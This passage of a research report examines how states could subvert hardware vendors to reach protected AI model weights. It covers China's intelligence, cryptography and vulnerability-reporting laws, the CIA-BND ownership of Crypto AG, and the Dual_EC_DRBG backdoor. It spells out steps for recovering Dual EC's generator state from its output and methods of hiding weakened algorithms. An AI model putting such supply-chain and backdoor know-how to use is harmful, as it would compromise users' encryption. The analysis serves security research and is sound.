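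Article 14 lets the agencies use that duty to require whatever help they need from a particular organisation or person. Under Article 16, officers with the right approval and documents can enter restricted places, question people, and examine or take files and other items. Anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work or leaks secrets about it risks a warning, up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime.

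Article 16 lets agencies compel disclosure, and this power could plausibly cover a signing key. Article 14 is broad enough to compel assistance, such as writing or signing firmware, because the law never defines the help agencies can require. The law has no equivalent of a capability notice, but Article 12 allows agencies to form cooperative relationships with organisations and entrust work to them. A standing arrangement with a chipmaker could achieve the same result.

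Several clauses limit these powers. Intelligence work must follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Officers must not exceed their authority or disclose trade secrets, and they face punishment if they do. Anyone can complain about an abuse, and the authority that receives the complaint must investigate promptly and report the result. But the law does not require a judge to approve demands, and it has no equivalent of Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses.

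Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, called the new obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" and warned of a shift from helping to catch spies to helping to spy. Carlsson (2025), however, argues in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish briefing, that the law mostly confirmed an existing practice, because the Chinese authorities could already obtain this kind of help through their power over people and companies.

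### Huawei's legal opinion and its critics

The law became an international issue when governments were deciding whether to let Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, build their mobile networks. Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and submitted it to the US communications regulator in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, set out its main claims:

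- No Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand that Huawei put backdoors in its networks.
- Safeguards in Chinese law protect the legitimate interests of businesses.
- The National Intelligence Law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China.
- The laws on terrorism and espionage allow agencies to demand help only for clear and specific purposes.

Huawei told the British parliament that Clifford Chance, a London law firm, had reviewed the opinion. Clifford Chance thought the analysis was sound but noted that the firm was not authorised to advise on Chinese law.

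Other lawyers disagreed. Lester Ross, a partner at an American firm in Beijing, told Yang that the point about backdoors was "disingenuous" because it did not address how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, called the question of territory a "red herring" because a company that refused the state would suffer consequences regardless of the law. Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, argued in remarks quoted in the article *Huawei* that the government has many ways to pressure a company besides prosecution, and that it "does not recognize any limits to government power".

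Chinese officials and scholars reject this reading. A deputy foreign minister said in 2019 that China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad. The Chinese research institute SIIS (2021) wrote that a US government report misinterpreted the intelligence and cryptography laws with "malicious extensions and subjective assumptions".

Zhong Lun was right that the National Intelligence Law does not mention backdoors, but the law doesn't exempt them either. A company that received a demand for a backdoor would have to rely on the law's general clauses about rights and lawful interests, which help only if somebody independent of the intelligence services enforces them.

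In *Beyond Huawei and TikTok*, Williams (2020) takes a more moderate position than Clarke. He thinks American politicians have overstated the Communist Party's control over companies, and he cites research on cases where Chinese companies resisted data requests unrelated to national security. But he finds it hard to imagine a Chinese company refusing to hand over data in a national security investigation, the way Apple refused the FBI.

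The US regulator, the FCC (2020), found that the Chinese government could also influence Huawei without a legal order, through subsidies, employee unions or threats. It barred the use of a federal subsidy fund to buy the company's equipment. Williams cites a study suggesting that companies may also volunteer access in the hope of favourable treatment later. A chipmaker that depends on state contracts might therefore help without anyone invoking Article 14.

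### What the cryptography rules protect

China's Cryptography Law, in force since 1 January 2020, addresses source code directly. It divides cryptography into core and ordinary cryptography, which protect state secrets, and commercial cryptography, which companies and citizens use for everything else. According to the China Justice Observer, a legal information site, a Communist Party office sets policy for the whole field.

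The government revised its detailed rules on commercial cryptography in April 2023. The China Justice Observer's *China to Regulate Commercial Cryptography* (2023) explains that the term covers products and services that use encryption to protect or authenticate information that is not a state secret. A TEE seems to fit this definition, since it does both.

Some commercial products need testing and certification. Steptoe's *The New Chinese Encryption Regime* explains that products affecting national security, the economy or the public interest go into an official catalogue of critical equipment. A chipmaker must submit any product in the catalogue to an approved laboratory, which might learn a good deal about how it works.

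The National People's Congress' *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019) prohibits officials from requiring companies or testing bodies "to reveal source code or other cryptography-related proprietary information". It also requires officials to keep any trade secrets they learn confidential.

A private signing key is plausibly proprietary information, although the law does not mention keys. The ban would not obviously prevent an official from asking a chipmaker to sign a finished build, since signing reveals neither the key nor any source code. It is also unclear whether the ban binds the intelligence services, because it appears in a passage about supervising the industry and applies to the cryptography authorities and "other relevant departments". A chipmaker could cite it with some confidence against an inspector who wanted its source code, but an intelligence officer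 could cite the National Intelligence Law's power to examine files.

### How a reported flaw reaches the state

In July 2021 China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry issued rules on security flaws in network products. The rules took effect on 1 September 2021. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, write that they apply to companies doing business in China and cover flaws in the products a company uses as well as those it makes. They cover hardware as well as software, according to USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter by a commission that advises the US Congress. A report passes through these steps:

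1. A company must keep a channel open for reports of flaws and store its records of them for at least six months.
2. When the company finds or learns of a flaw in its product, it must arrange a timely fix and help users protect themselves.
3. Within 48 hours of discovering the flaw, the company must report it to a database run by the industry ministry.
4. The ministry passes the report to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, the national centre that coordinates responses to cyberattacks.
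5. CNCERT/CC runs its own database and shares its contents with partner organisations. One partner is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another is Topsec, a military contractor linked to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer.

The rules also bar researchers from publishing a flaw before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the vendor and the ministry. Researchers cannot release code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A researcher in China may therefore tell AMD about a flaw in an AMD chip, but if the rules apply to AMD, the report starts the 48-hour period. A vendor that fails to fix or report a flaw risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, according to the law firm Garrigues.

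Delaying publication of a flaw until there is a fix is normal elsewhere, because early publication helps criminals. The Chinese system is unusual in requiring that the government be told about the flaw first. In the United States, reporting is voluntary. Cary told The Record that an American equivalent would make everyone report flaws to the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, and bring in the CIA and the NSA as partners in its database.

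### Why early knowledge can replace a signature

The EntrySign flaw let outsiders forge AMD's microcode. A state that learned of the flaw before AMD fixed it would have had much the same power as one that had compelled AMD to sign malicious microcode, but without approaching the company. No employee would have handled a suspicious request, and an investigator who later found the flaw would correctly have concluded that it was an honest mistake.

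Attestation would not have protected customers either, because there is no safer firmware version for them to demand until the vendor fixes the flaw.

However, the state cannot choose which mistakes a vendor makes, and it may not have long to use them. Cary and Del Rosso say software flaws quickly lose their usefulness, and cite an estimate of nine days between report and fix in 2018 and 2019. Firmware fixes usually take longer to reach users, as the fix for EntrySign did. A planted weakness can last for years if nobody notices it, but someone else may take it over, as intruders did with one in Juniper's firewalls in 2012.

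In the single-server case, a flaw like EntrySign would replace only the chipmaker's help, and the state would still need access to the server.

### Evidence that agencies use reported flaws

The suspicion that Chinese intelligence exploits reported flaws predates the 2021 rules. The Ministry of State Security runs a separate national database to which companies and researchers submit flaws. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and found signs that the ministry had delayed publishing serious flaws so that its hackers could use them. Cary and Del Rosso write that historical data was removed from the database's website after the analysis appeared.

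In the same year, the police ministry stopped Chinese researchers from travelling to foreign hacking competitions, which pay contestants for finding flaws that vendors then fix. The head of Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, said that flaws were "important strategic resources" and should stay in China. According to the Insurance Journal (2025), later leaked files attributed to i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, show employees discussing a request to the police ministry for flaws found at the Tianfu Cup, a domestic competition. This suggests that the ministry may have received some of those flaws.

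Cary and Del Rosso used official documents, database websites and membership lists to trace which organisations receive vulnerability reports. They found that 151 companies supported the state security ministry's database in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, including five critical ones. They added up the minimum requirements for all members and calculated that the ministry receives at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones.

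Those figures come from quotas rather than a count of actual submissions. They cover the older database, which members join voluntarily, and not the compulsory reports under the 2021 rules. The two systems overlap, since 48 of the 103 companies the authors identified in the industry ministry's system also support the older database. But the authors could see little of the ministry's system, which admits only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number.

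They found indirect signs that the new system was not helping vendors much. CNCERT/CC published a few hundred flaws in industrial control equipment each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. At least one foreign company that reported its own flaws told the authors it received no reports in return about flaws others had found in its products. The authors suspect that the ministry was not passing reports to vendors, but acknowledge that the new system probably also caused bureaucratic problems, which could explain part of the decline in published flaws.

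Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days, or flaws that have no fix yet, and called this a "likely" result of the new rules. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. Restrictions on foreign competitions and greater spending on research could also have contributed.

None of this evidence traces a particular flaw from a compulsory report to an attack. There is also a defensive reason to collect reports, because Chinese security companies can learn to detect attacks before vendors release fixes if they can see the reports. But attackers can use the same information, and the reports go to organisations that do both defensive and offensive work. A chipmaker therefore has enough reason to assume that an intelligence service could learn of any flaw it reports.

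### The amended Cybersecurity Law

Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. They raised the maximum fine for the most serious failures to 10 million yuan and added provisions on AI. The duty to report flaws continues. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes duties to act immediately on a flaw, notify users and inform the authorities, alongside the requirement to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days.

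Two older provisions are more relevant to malicious firmware. The first requires network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. A company that only sells chips might not be a network operator, but one that runs an attestation or update service could be. The second forbids suppliers from putting malicious programs in their products. A chipmaker could cite this ban if an agency asked it to sign firmware that copied protected memory. The agency might reply that a program is not malicious if the state has lawfully required it, and no published case resolves this question.

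### A Chinese chipmaker and a foreign one

Huawei also makes AI processors, and FDD (2026), an American think tank, describes it as a key provider of computing power in China. If an AI company kept its weights on a server in China that used Huawei's chips, Huawei and the cloud provider would both have a duty to help the intelligence services. One agency could therefore require Huawei to sign code, the cloud provider to install it, and both to keep it secret. American investigators would probably need a separate order for each company.

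If the AI developer were Chinese, the agency could ask it for the weights directly. The agency would have more reason to approach the chipmaker if the developer were foreign, or if the agency wanted to keep a Chinese developer from finding out.

A server outside China would be harder to reach. Huawei could still sign the firmware in China, but a foreign cloud provider would have no duty under Chinese law to install it. If the server belonged to one of Huawei's foreign subsidiaries, the dispute over the law's territorial reach would matter. Zhong Lun's opinion is that the law does not apply to such subsidiaries. Carlsson finds nothing in the law that prevents it from covering a whole Chinese corporate group, and notes that the parent could instruct its subsidiaries to cooperate.

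Carlsson reads the law as covering an American vendor's Chinese branch but not its foreign parent. On that reading, a Chinese agency could not use the law to order AMD's headquarters to sign anything, but it could approach AMD's staff in China. The US counterintelligence centre (NCSC, 2023) warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American companies in China to assist with intelligence work.

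Such an employee's usefulness would depend on what the vendor let them do. An engineer with no access to the signing equipment could not sign firmware, but might be able to copy source code, pass on a list of unfixed flaws, or add a subtle error that the company then signed without noticing. The secrecy duty would forbid the engineer to tell their employer, so the vendor would be subverted without its knowledge, even though the engineer had acted under legal compulsion. Restricting access by nationality would not remove the risk because, as Carlsson points out, the authorities can also pressure people abroad through family or property in China.

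The vulnerability rules affect a foreign vendor more directly, since they can apply to any company that does business in China, even if no agency approaches its staff. To comply, a vendor would have to tell the Chinese government about a serious flaw within two days, probably long before it could protect its customers. Cary and Del Rosso found a handful of foreign companies on a list of those reporting flaws in their own industrial products. Chinese officials also suspect foreign vendors, and have questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips.

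### Remedies and documented cases

An American company can ask a judge to cancel an order before it complies, as Apple did in public and Yahoo did in secret. In China, a company can complain to the authorities that an officer broke the law, but Yang found no public example of a company refusing such a request except by leaving the country. A partner at a Chinese law firm told her that "China does not have such a litigation path". Zhong Lun replied that the lack of published precedents was normal because such cases were rare.

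Williams attributes the difference mainly to China's courts, which are not independent and are especially weak in cases the government considers sensitive. The difference matters less when an American company chooses not to object, as Apple and Yahoo did at other times.

In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo had given the authorities information about his emails. In December 2021 China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because the company had not promptly told it about a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library. Alibaba had reported the flaw to Log4j's developers.

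No public case shows a Chinese agency ordering a vendor to sign malicious firmware or surrender a signing key. American officials alleged in 2020 that Huawei had been able to enter mobile networks secretly since 2009, through access points meant for the police. But they would not say whether they had seen Huawei use this access, according to Techdirt's *US Takes Baby Steps Toward Providing Actual Public Evidence Of Huawei Spying* (2020). Even if the allegation is correct, it does not show that the Chinese government ordered Huawei to do anything.

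CSIS's *China’s Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains* makes the stronger claim that Chinese laws give the state authority to "insert, preserve, and exploit" weaknesses in private companies' products. This is an inference from broad wording, since the National Intelligence Law does not mention inserting weaknesses. It is still a reasonable prediction of what an agency could obtain, because a company could do little to resist. Anyone who revealed such an order would risk detention or prosecution, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that no agency has ever issued one.

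## Crypto AG: a manufacturer secretly owned by intelligence agencies

From 1970, American and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company whose cipher machines governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. As owners, they could weaken the machines without a legal order. The public learned who had owned the company only in February 2020, when German, Swiss and American journalists reported on leaked internal histories by the CIA and the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, by two specialists who advised the journalists on technical matters, gives a detailed account based on those histories.

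### From an understanding to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, the founder of Crypto AG, had become rich in the Second World War by selling the US government the design of a cipher machine. He was a friend of William Friedman, later the chief cryptologist of the NSA, the American codebreaking agency. By 1950 American codebreakers could read the messages of most countries, many of which used Hagelin's machines, but Hagelin was developing a stronger model. Friedman proposed that Hagelin sell only "readable" machines, whose encryption the Americans could break, and let the Americans control sales of the new model. In return Hagelin would receive $700,000.

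Friedman's superiors rejected the proposal twice because they did not trust Hagelin. Hagelin acted as though they had accepted it, sending the Americans details of his customers and a prototype of the new machine. The two sides revised this unwritten understanding in 1953, 1955 and 1957. The Americans also had leverage over him because they could ruin his sales by releasing surplus wartime machines onto the market.

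In November 1960 the CIA replaced the understanding with a written licensing agreement. It let Hagelin sell anything to NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland, but restricted what he could sell elsewhere. The CIA paid him $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant.

At first, the agreement only kept the company from selling strong machines to certain customers. When the industry moved from mechanical to electronic machines, Hagelin's engineers knew little about electronics, so the NSA designed the encryption for the company's first electronic machine and delivered the design in March 1965. The agency could now build weaknesses into new products.

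The arrangement still depended on Hagelin, who was in his seventies and wanted to sell. In 1967 French and German intelligence offered to buy the company. The Americans eventually joined the Germans and shut out the French. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG for 25 million Swiss francs, about $7 million, and each took half. They called the operation Thesaurus and renamed it Rubicon in 1987. The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1994, and the CIA remained the sole owner until 2018.

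### How the owners hid

In 1950 Hagelin set up a holding company in Liechtenstein, mainly to reduce his taxes, and the agencies later reused it. It had bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates, so no register had to name the owner. A Liechtenstein law firm provided the ostensible owner and declined to discuss its clients' affairs.

Each intermediary in the 1970 sale knew only about the next one. The law firm believed a trust company in Munich was the owner. The trust company believed it was acting for the West German government's property office, which the BND used as cover. The BND then gave the CIA its half under a separate memorandum, so even the trust company did not know Americans were involved.

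The agencies also arranged for Siemens, the German electronics company, to pose as the owner if anyone got past these layers. This was believable because Siemens already advised Crypto AG on new products. When the agencies asked Motorola's chief executive for help, they let him think that Siemens owned the company. Around 2000, Crypto AG's chief executive cited the Liechtenstein holding company as proof that no third party could be involved.

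### How weak algorithms reached customers

The new electronic machines used shift registers, which hold rows of bits. At each step the bits in a register move along one place, the bit at the end becomes output, and the machine fills the gap by combining bits from selected positions. This produces a very long stream of bits that appears random, which the machine uses to encrypt the message. The choice of positions and the way the registers are linked determine how hard the stream is for an outsider to work out. Peter Jenks, an NSA mathematician, found an arrangement whose output looked random but that the NSA could exploit.

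In most models the weakness reduced the computing power needed to break a message but did not reveal the key, so the agencies still had to intercept the traffic and break the encryption. One voice encryptor was cruder and hid the key in the signal that synchronised the two machines at the start of a call.

The weak designs reached Crypto AG by two routes. The NSA passed its algorithms through Intercom Associates, a CIA cover company, to Motorola, which built them into products it developed for Crypto AG. The NSA's German counterpart, the ZfCh, worked through Siemens, whose advisory board influenced Crypto AG's designs. Engineers in Switzerland could therefore believe the algorithms came from outside experts.

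The owners initially agreed that all NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland could buy secure versions. Over time, the NSA moved several allies, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, to the list of countries sold weak machines, although the BND objected. Selling different versions did not in itself look suspicious, because the company's engineers modified machines for almost any customer who asked.

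According to the CIA's internal history, the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted in 1977, and would have read 29% or less without Crypto AG. The second figure is a counterfactual estimate that outsiders cannot check, and the agency had an interest in recording a success. The GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence, obtained a copy of the history and found it authentic, but with errors about events in Switzerland (*Fall Crypto AG*, 2020).

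### Customers and engineers who found the weaknesses

Very few people at Crypto AG knew who owned it. The rest of the staff were trying to build good machines, which constantly put the intelligence operation at risk.

By 1976 two customers, Italy and Egypt, had found a weakness in the H-460, the company's first electronic machine. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, recalled the machines and had them fitted with a better algorithm, different for each customer. The NSA could still break the new algorithms, but needed more computing power. The owners repeatedly handled complaints this way, strengthening the encryption but leaving it breakable.

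After Austria and Yugoslavia discovered a weakness that the ZfCh had put in a machine, Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, removed it in 1974. He then gave Syria a secure version of the voice encryptor that had been leaking its keys, so the NSA could no longer read Syrian traffic. Wagner dismissed him in March 1977. The NSA and the CIA opposed the dismissal because they feared what an angry former employee might do, and they tried to find him another job without his knowledge.

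Frutiger gave a different account to a Swiss newspaper in 2020, saying that he had known about the operation, cooperated with it, and resigned for reasons of conscience. Minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola support his claim that he knew, since they list him alongside CIA and NSA representatives. But if he was cooperating, his repairs show that even an insider could not be relied on to keep the machines weak.

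GPDel found that in 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research, whom the report does not name, contacted the Swiss federal police through army acquaintances. He correctly told them that German and American intelligence owned the company and ordered it to weaken machines for export. The police asked the army's signals office to examine a suspect machine, but the office only obtained one in 1982, from a neighbouring country. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuitry did not match the user documentation.

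In February 1979 Jürg Spörndli, an engineer who did not know who owned the company, found a flaw in its most important products, the HC-500 series. An attacker who knew or could guess 100 characters of an original message could break the encryption. The company had already sold more than 1,700 of these machines, and the NSA had expected their algorithm to last at least 20 years. The NSA quickly designed a replacement, which technicians installed by soldering in new memory chips.

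The Argentine navy found the same weakness that June and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. He offered the NSA's replacement, and the Argentines accepted it. They also wanted Crypto AG to keep the flaw secret from neighbouring countries so that Argentina could exploit it. Crypto Museum reports that the CIA suspected Frutiger of tipping off the Argentines but never proved it.

Spörndli had also devised a repair that would have made a teleprinter encryptor used by Egypt unbreakable, but management delivered the NSA's weaker version. According to Crypto Museum's *Crypto AG*, he later said a manager had told him several times to replace his algorithm with one that was clearly worse. Another new engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed an encryptor so strong that the NSA had to produce a chip to weaken it. By then the factory could no longer stop the first 50 secure units, but the owners accepted this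 because the buyers were banks.

Managers could overrule their engineers but had trouble giving a convincing technical reason. The owners eventually solved this by recruiting Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor who knew about the operation and reported directly to the chief executive. He altered his colleagues' secure designs so that the agencies could read the messages, and he had the academic standing to defend the changes. In 1981 he replaced the HC-500 algorithm with one that resisted an advanced form of the attack Spörndli had found but that the agencies could still break.

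After losing the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina learned that British and American intelligence had broken its encryption. Widman, who also dealt with customers, told the Argentines that the problem was their old analogue voice scramblers and that the HC-500 was secure, and they kept buying from Crypto AG.

Customers who left Crypto AG could not be sure of finding a more secure supplier. Egypt turned to the Austrian company Mils Electronic, which Crypto Museum says was also under BND control, although it isn't clear how much this affected its machines. BND sources describe a wider policy of offering new manufacturers help with algorithms and export licences if they made equipment whose messages the agencies could read. Gretag, a Swiss competitor, refused to cooperate, and the agencies spread damaging stories about its products.

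### The arrest of Hans Bühler

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, Crypto AG's leading salesman, who did not know who owned the company. He spent about nine months in prison. Crypto Museum's history of the company says the Iranians questioned him about rigged machines. Its separate account of the operation says the charges did not mention them, and that the CIA later concluded Iran had wanted a hostage to exchange for an Iranian held in Switzerland. Either way, the agencies had let an employee who was unaware of the risk travel to a target country. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring ask in *Operation Rubicon* what duty of care the agencies owed to such employees.

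The BND secretly paid the $1 million bail after the White House rejected a plan for the CIA to pay half. Crypto AG then dismissed Bühler, again against its owners' wishes, and he told journalists that the company's machines contained backdoors.

The police reopened their inquiries in 1994 and interviewed Bühler again, along with 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. According to GPDel, only two people could describe tampering, while the others had merely heard rumours. The police traced the ownership to a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital but got no further, and they closed the investigation in 1995. Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that the American and German services owned the company, but it told the police that it had no evidence of this.

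In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun published details of the Motorola meeting and named an NSA cryptographer who attended. Crypto AG dismissed the story as "pure invention". The Bühler affair had already helped persuade the BND to leave, but the CIA kept the company for more than 20 years after these reports. The operation survived accusations from former employees while nobody could document who owned the company.

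### The Swiss inquiry

The GPDel opened its inquiry on 13 February 2020, two days after the press revelations, and published its findings that November. It concluded that Swiss intelligence had first gathered information about the weak machines on its own, and later received it with American consent. The committee held that, because the two sides were acting by agreement, the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. Successive defence ministers were not told until 2019.

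The committee considered the cooperation legal, and Swiss law still allows the country's intelligence service to work with a foreign one and use a Swiss company to spy on other countries. A customer who buys from a neutral country because it distrusts the great powers may therefore get less protection than it expects. The committee found no sign that Crypto AG had sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, which had their own experts to check them. It recommended that the Swiss government stop buying encryption from foreign suppliers. That advice would be hard to follow for server processors, because few companies make them.

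A criminal investigation ended without charges. Police had seized almost 400 machines from two successor companies, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), the government's reply to the inquiry. The prosecutors assumed that Crypto AG had exported weakened machines but found that the intelligence cooperation had a sufficient legal basis from 2002. One of the successors, Crypto International, had bought the foreign business in 2018, possibly without knowing about the CIA's role. The government withdrew Crypto International's general export licence in December 2019, when officials already knew that journalists were investigating Crypto AG. In July 2020, five months after the revelations, a Swiss newspaper reported that Crypto International was about to dismiss 83 of its 85 staff.

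### What carries over to a chipmaker

Secret ownership of the whole company is the part of this history least likely to recur at AMD, Intel or Nvidia. Two agencies could buy Crypto AG for $7 million and hide the shares in Liechtenstein. The large chipmakers are worth far more, their shares trade publicly, and American rules require investors to disclose holdings above 5%. A government can hold shares openly, but then customers know.

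A large chipmaker also has many more people who might notice a weak design. Crypto AG had about 180 employees in its new building in 1966 and about 150 when it split up in 2018, while the chipmakers each employ tens of thousands. A handful of Crypto AG's engineers repeatedly found and repaired the weaknesses the NSA had put in the algorithms, so a deliberate flaw in a chip's key generator would have to survive far more scrutiny. A malicious signature would be easier to hide, because most of a chipmaker's engineers would never see firmware that the company signed for one server, whereas Crypto AG's engineers had to build and maintain the weak algorithms.

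Outside researchers would also make a general weakness harder to hide. Crypto AG sold mainly to governments, which had reasons to keep any flaw they found secret, as Argentina did. Anyone can buy a server processor, and the academics and company researchers who found ROCA and EntrySign wanted to publish. Outside researchers would be much less likely to obtain a build intended for a single chip.

The agencies also benefited from controlling secret algorithms. Chipmakers now mostly use published encryption standards, which cryptographers have studied widely. By the late 1980s, the NSA had recognised that academic scrutiny was making exploitable algorithms harder to design. But a published standard does not protect users if the chip generates predictable keys or the manufacturer keeps copies of them, and those parts of a chip's design and production remain largely private.

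The way Crypto AG handled complaints applies more easily to cloud computing. Its customers could often tell that something was wrong, but they depended on Crypto AG to fix it. A cloud customer who finds a flaw in a processor is in a similar position, because the chip accepts only firmware signed by its vendor. The customer can test whether an update fixes the reported flaw, but would struggle to confirm that the update contains no other flaws.

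A state seeking secret ownership today might do better to buy a small supplier. Chipmakers license parts of their designs from other companies, possibly including a random number generator. The chipmaker's engineers might include a weakened generator in good faith, much as Crypto AG's engineers received algorithms through Motorola and Siemens. In the single-server case, that generator could expose the key to the weights, but only if the state had planted the weakness before the chip was made.

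## Dual_EC_DRBG: a weakened standard adopted through contracts

A state can get a weakened random number generator into a company's products without owning the company. In the early 2000s the NSA designed a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, and several standards bodies adopted it. According to later news reports, the NSA paid one American security company to make Dual EC the default in its software, and the Pentagon made it a condition of some future contracts with another. In 2012 intruders took over the weakness in the second company's firewalls. The case is therefore an unusually direct test of the claim that a weakness can be NOBUS, meaning that only its maker can exploit it.

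### How one output gives away the rest

A computer collects true randomness slowly, so it uses a generator to stretch a small random seed into a long stream of numbers. The generator keeps a secret number called the state, from which it computes its next output and its next state. Anyone who learns the state can predict all later outputs.

Dual EC does this with an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a particular equation. A rule for adding points lets a computer add a point P to itself s times, which mathematicians write as sP. This is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from P and sP to s on a curve of the size Dual EC uses. The standard specifies two public points, P and Q. If x( ) means the x-coordinate of a point and s₀ is the starting state, the generator makes three calculations:

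- s₁ = x(s₀P) updates the state.
- r₁ = x(s₁Q) gives a 32-byte number. The generator drops the first two bytes and outputs the other 30.
- s₂ = x(s₁P) gives the state for the next output.

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, showed how to get from one output to the next state. The attacker needs a secret number d for which P = dQ, and proceeds as follows:

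1. The attacker sees 30 of the 32 bytes of r₁ and tries every value for the missing two, which gives 2^16, or 65,536, candidates.
2. About half of these are not the x-coordinate of any point on the curve. That leaves about 32,768, one of which belongs to s₁Q.
3. The attacker multiplies each remaining point by d. For the right one, d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P, and the x-coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the next state.
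4. To find out which candidate is right, the attacker calculates the output that each one predicts and compares it with the next two bytes that the device reveals.

A wrong candidate has a one in 65,536 chance of matching two bytes, so hardly any match. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, by Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, reports that in practice one to three possible states usually remain.

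The computation needed grows quickly as the attacker sees fewer bytes of output. With 28 visible bytes, there are 2^32 candidates, or about 4.3 billion. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes experiments on TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, in which a cluster of 16 processors needed under three seconds with 30 bytes and about an hour with 28. With fewer than about 26, the attack becomes impractical. An attacker who recovers the state can predict later outputs but not earlier ones.

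### Why no test of the output reveals the back door

Every possible Q has a matching d, which matters only if someone knows it. An honest designer picks Q so that nobody knows d. A dishonest one picks a secret number first, multiplies P by it to get Q, and derives d from the secret number. Both methods produce a point that looks random, and the generator's output has the same statistical properties either way, so testing the output cannot reveal whether anyone knows d.

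Dual EC's output has a slight bias, which the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen reported to NIST in March 2006. But the bias arises because the generator drops too few bits, and appears whoever chose Q. Checkoway and colleagues measured it and concluded that an observer would need tens or hundreds of thousands of connections just to recognise that a device was using Dual EC.

Any reassurance therefore has to come from how the designer chose Q. A designer can hash a published seed and turn the result into a point. Nobody can pick a seed that produces a point whose d they already know, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

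### How the NSA's design became a standard

Bernstein and colleagues reconstructed the history from public records and documents that NIST released. In 2003 the American delegation to ISO, the international standards organisation, objected to an entire draft standard on random numbers and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. ISO published a standard containing the generator in 2005. NIST's documents did not name the NSA as the designer, but John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, later confirmed that the agency had provided Dual EC.

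In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson answered that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key". Anyone who knew that private key could easily calculate d. Johnson wrote that the designers could have generated Q more safely, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and did not allow him to discuss it in public.

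Before NIST finished its work, two employees of the Canadian company Certicom described the back door in a January 2005 patent application, along with ways to use and prevent it. The US patent office sent the application to the Defense Department for a secrecy review, and Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew of the back door no later than April 2005. When members of the American standards committee raised the problem, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

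NIST published its standard in June 2006 with Dual EC as one of four approved generators. An appendix explained how users could generate their own points, but only products that used the NSA's points could receive federal certification. So a company that wanted to sell a certified product with Dual EC had to accept a Q whose origin it could not check.

When Shumow and Ferguson presented their attack in 2007, they said they did not know whether the designer had d, and they did not accuse NIST of planting a back door. Schneier (2007) was blunter. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, he wrote that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST told him it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers and that it would keep the generator in the standard.

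In 2014, Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said the agency had wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and had been content for other users to choose their own points. The certification rule fits badly with that innocent explanation. George also challenged critics to show that they could exploit the generator in practice with points of their own, and researchers did so in the experiments on TLS. No public document proves that the NSA kept d, but it is hard to think of a good reason for stopping Johnson from discussing a safer Q.

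### The RSA contract

The American company RSA sold BSAFE, a package of encryption software that other companies built into their products. The Reuters article *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, December 2013) reported that the NSA had secretly paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the package's default generator, citing two people familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division of RSA had earned in the previous year.

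The NSA gained more by paying to make Dual EC the default in BSAFE than by getting it onto a list of options, because product developers who never thought about random numbers would use whatever generator BSAFE supplied.

RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator or signing any contract intended to weaken its products. It said it chose Dual EC as the default in 2004, when the NSA "had a trusted role" in improving encryption, and relied on NIST's judgement after concerns arose in 2007. It did not say whether the NSA had paid it. Several current and former employees told Menn that officials had misled the company by presenting Dual EC as a secure advance.

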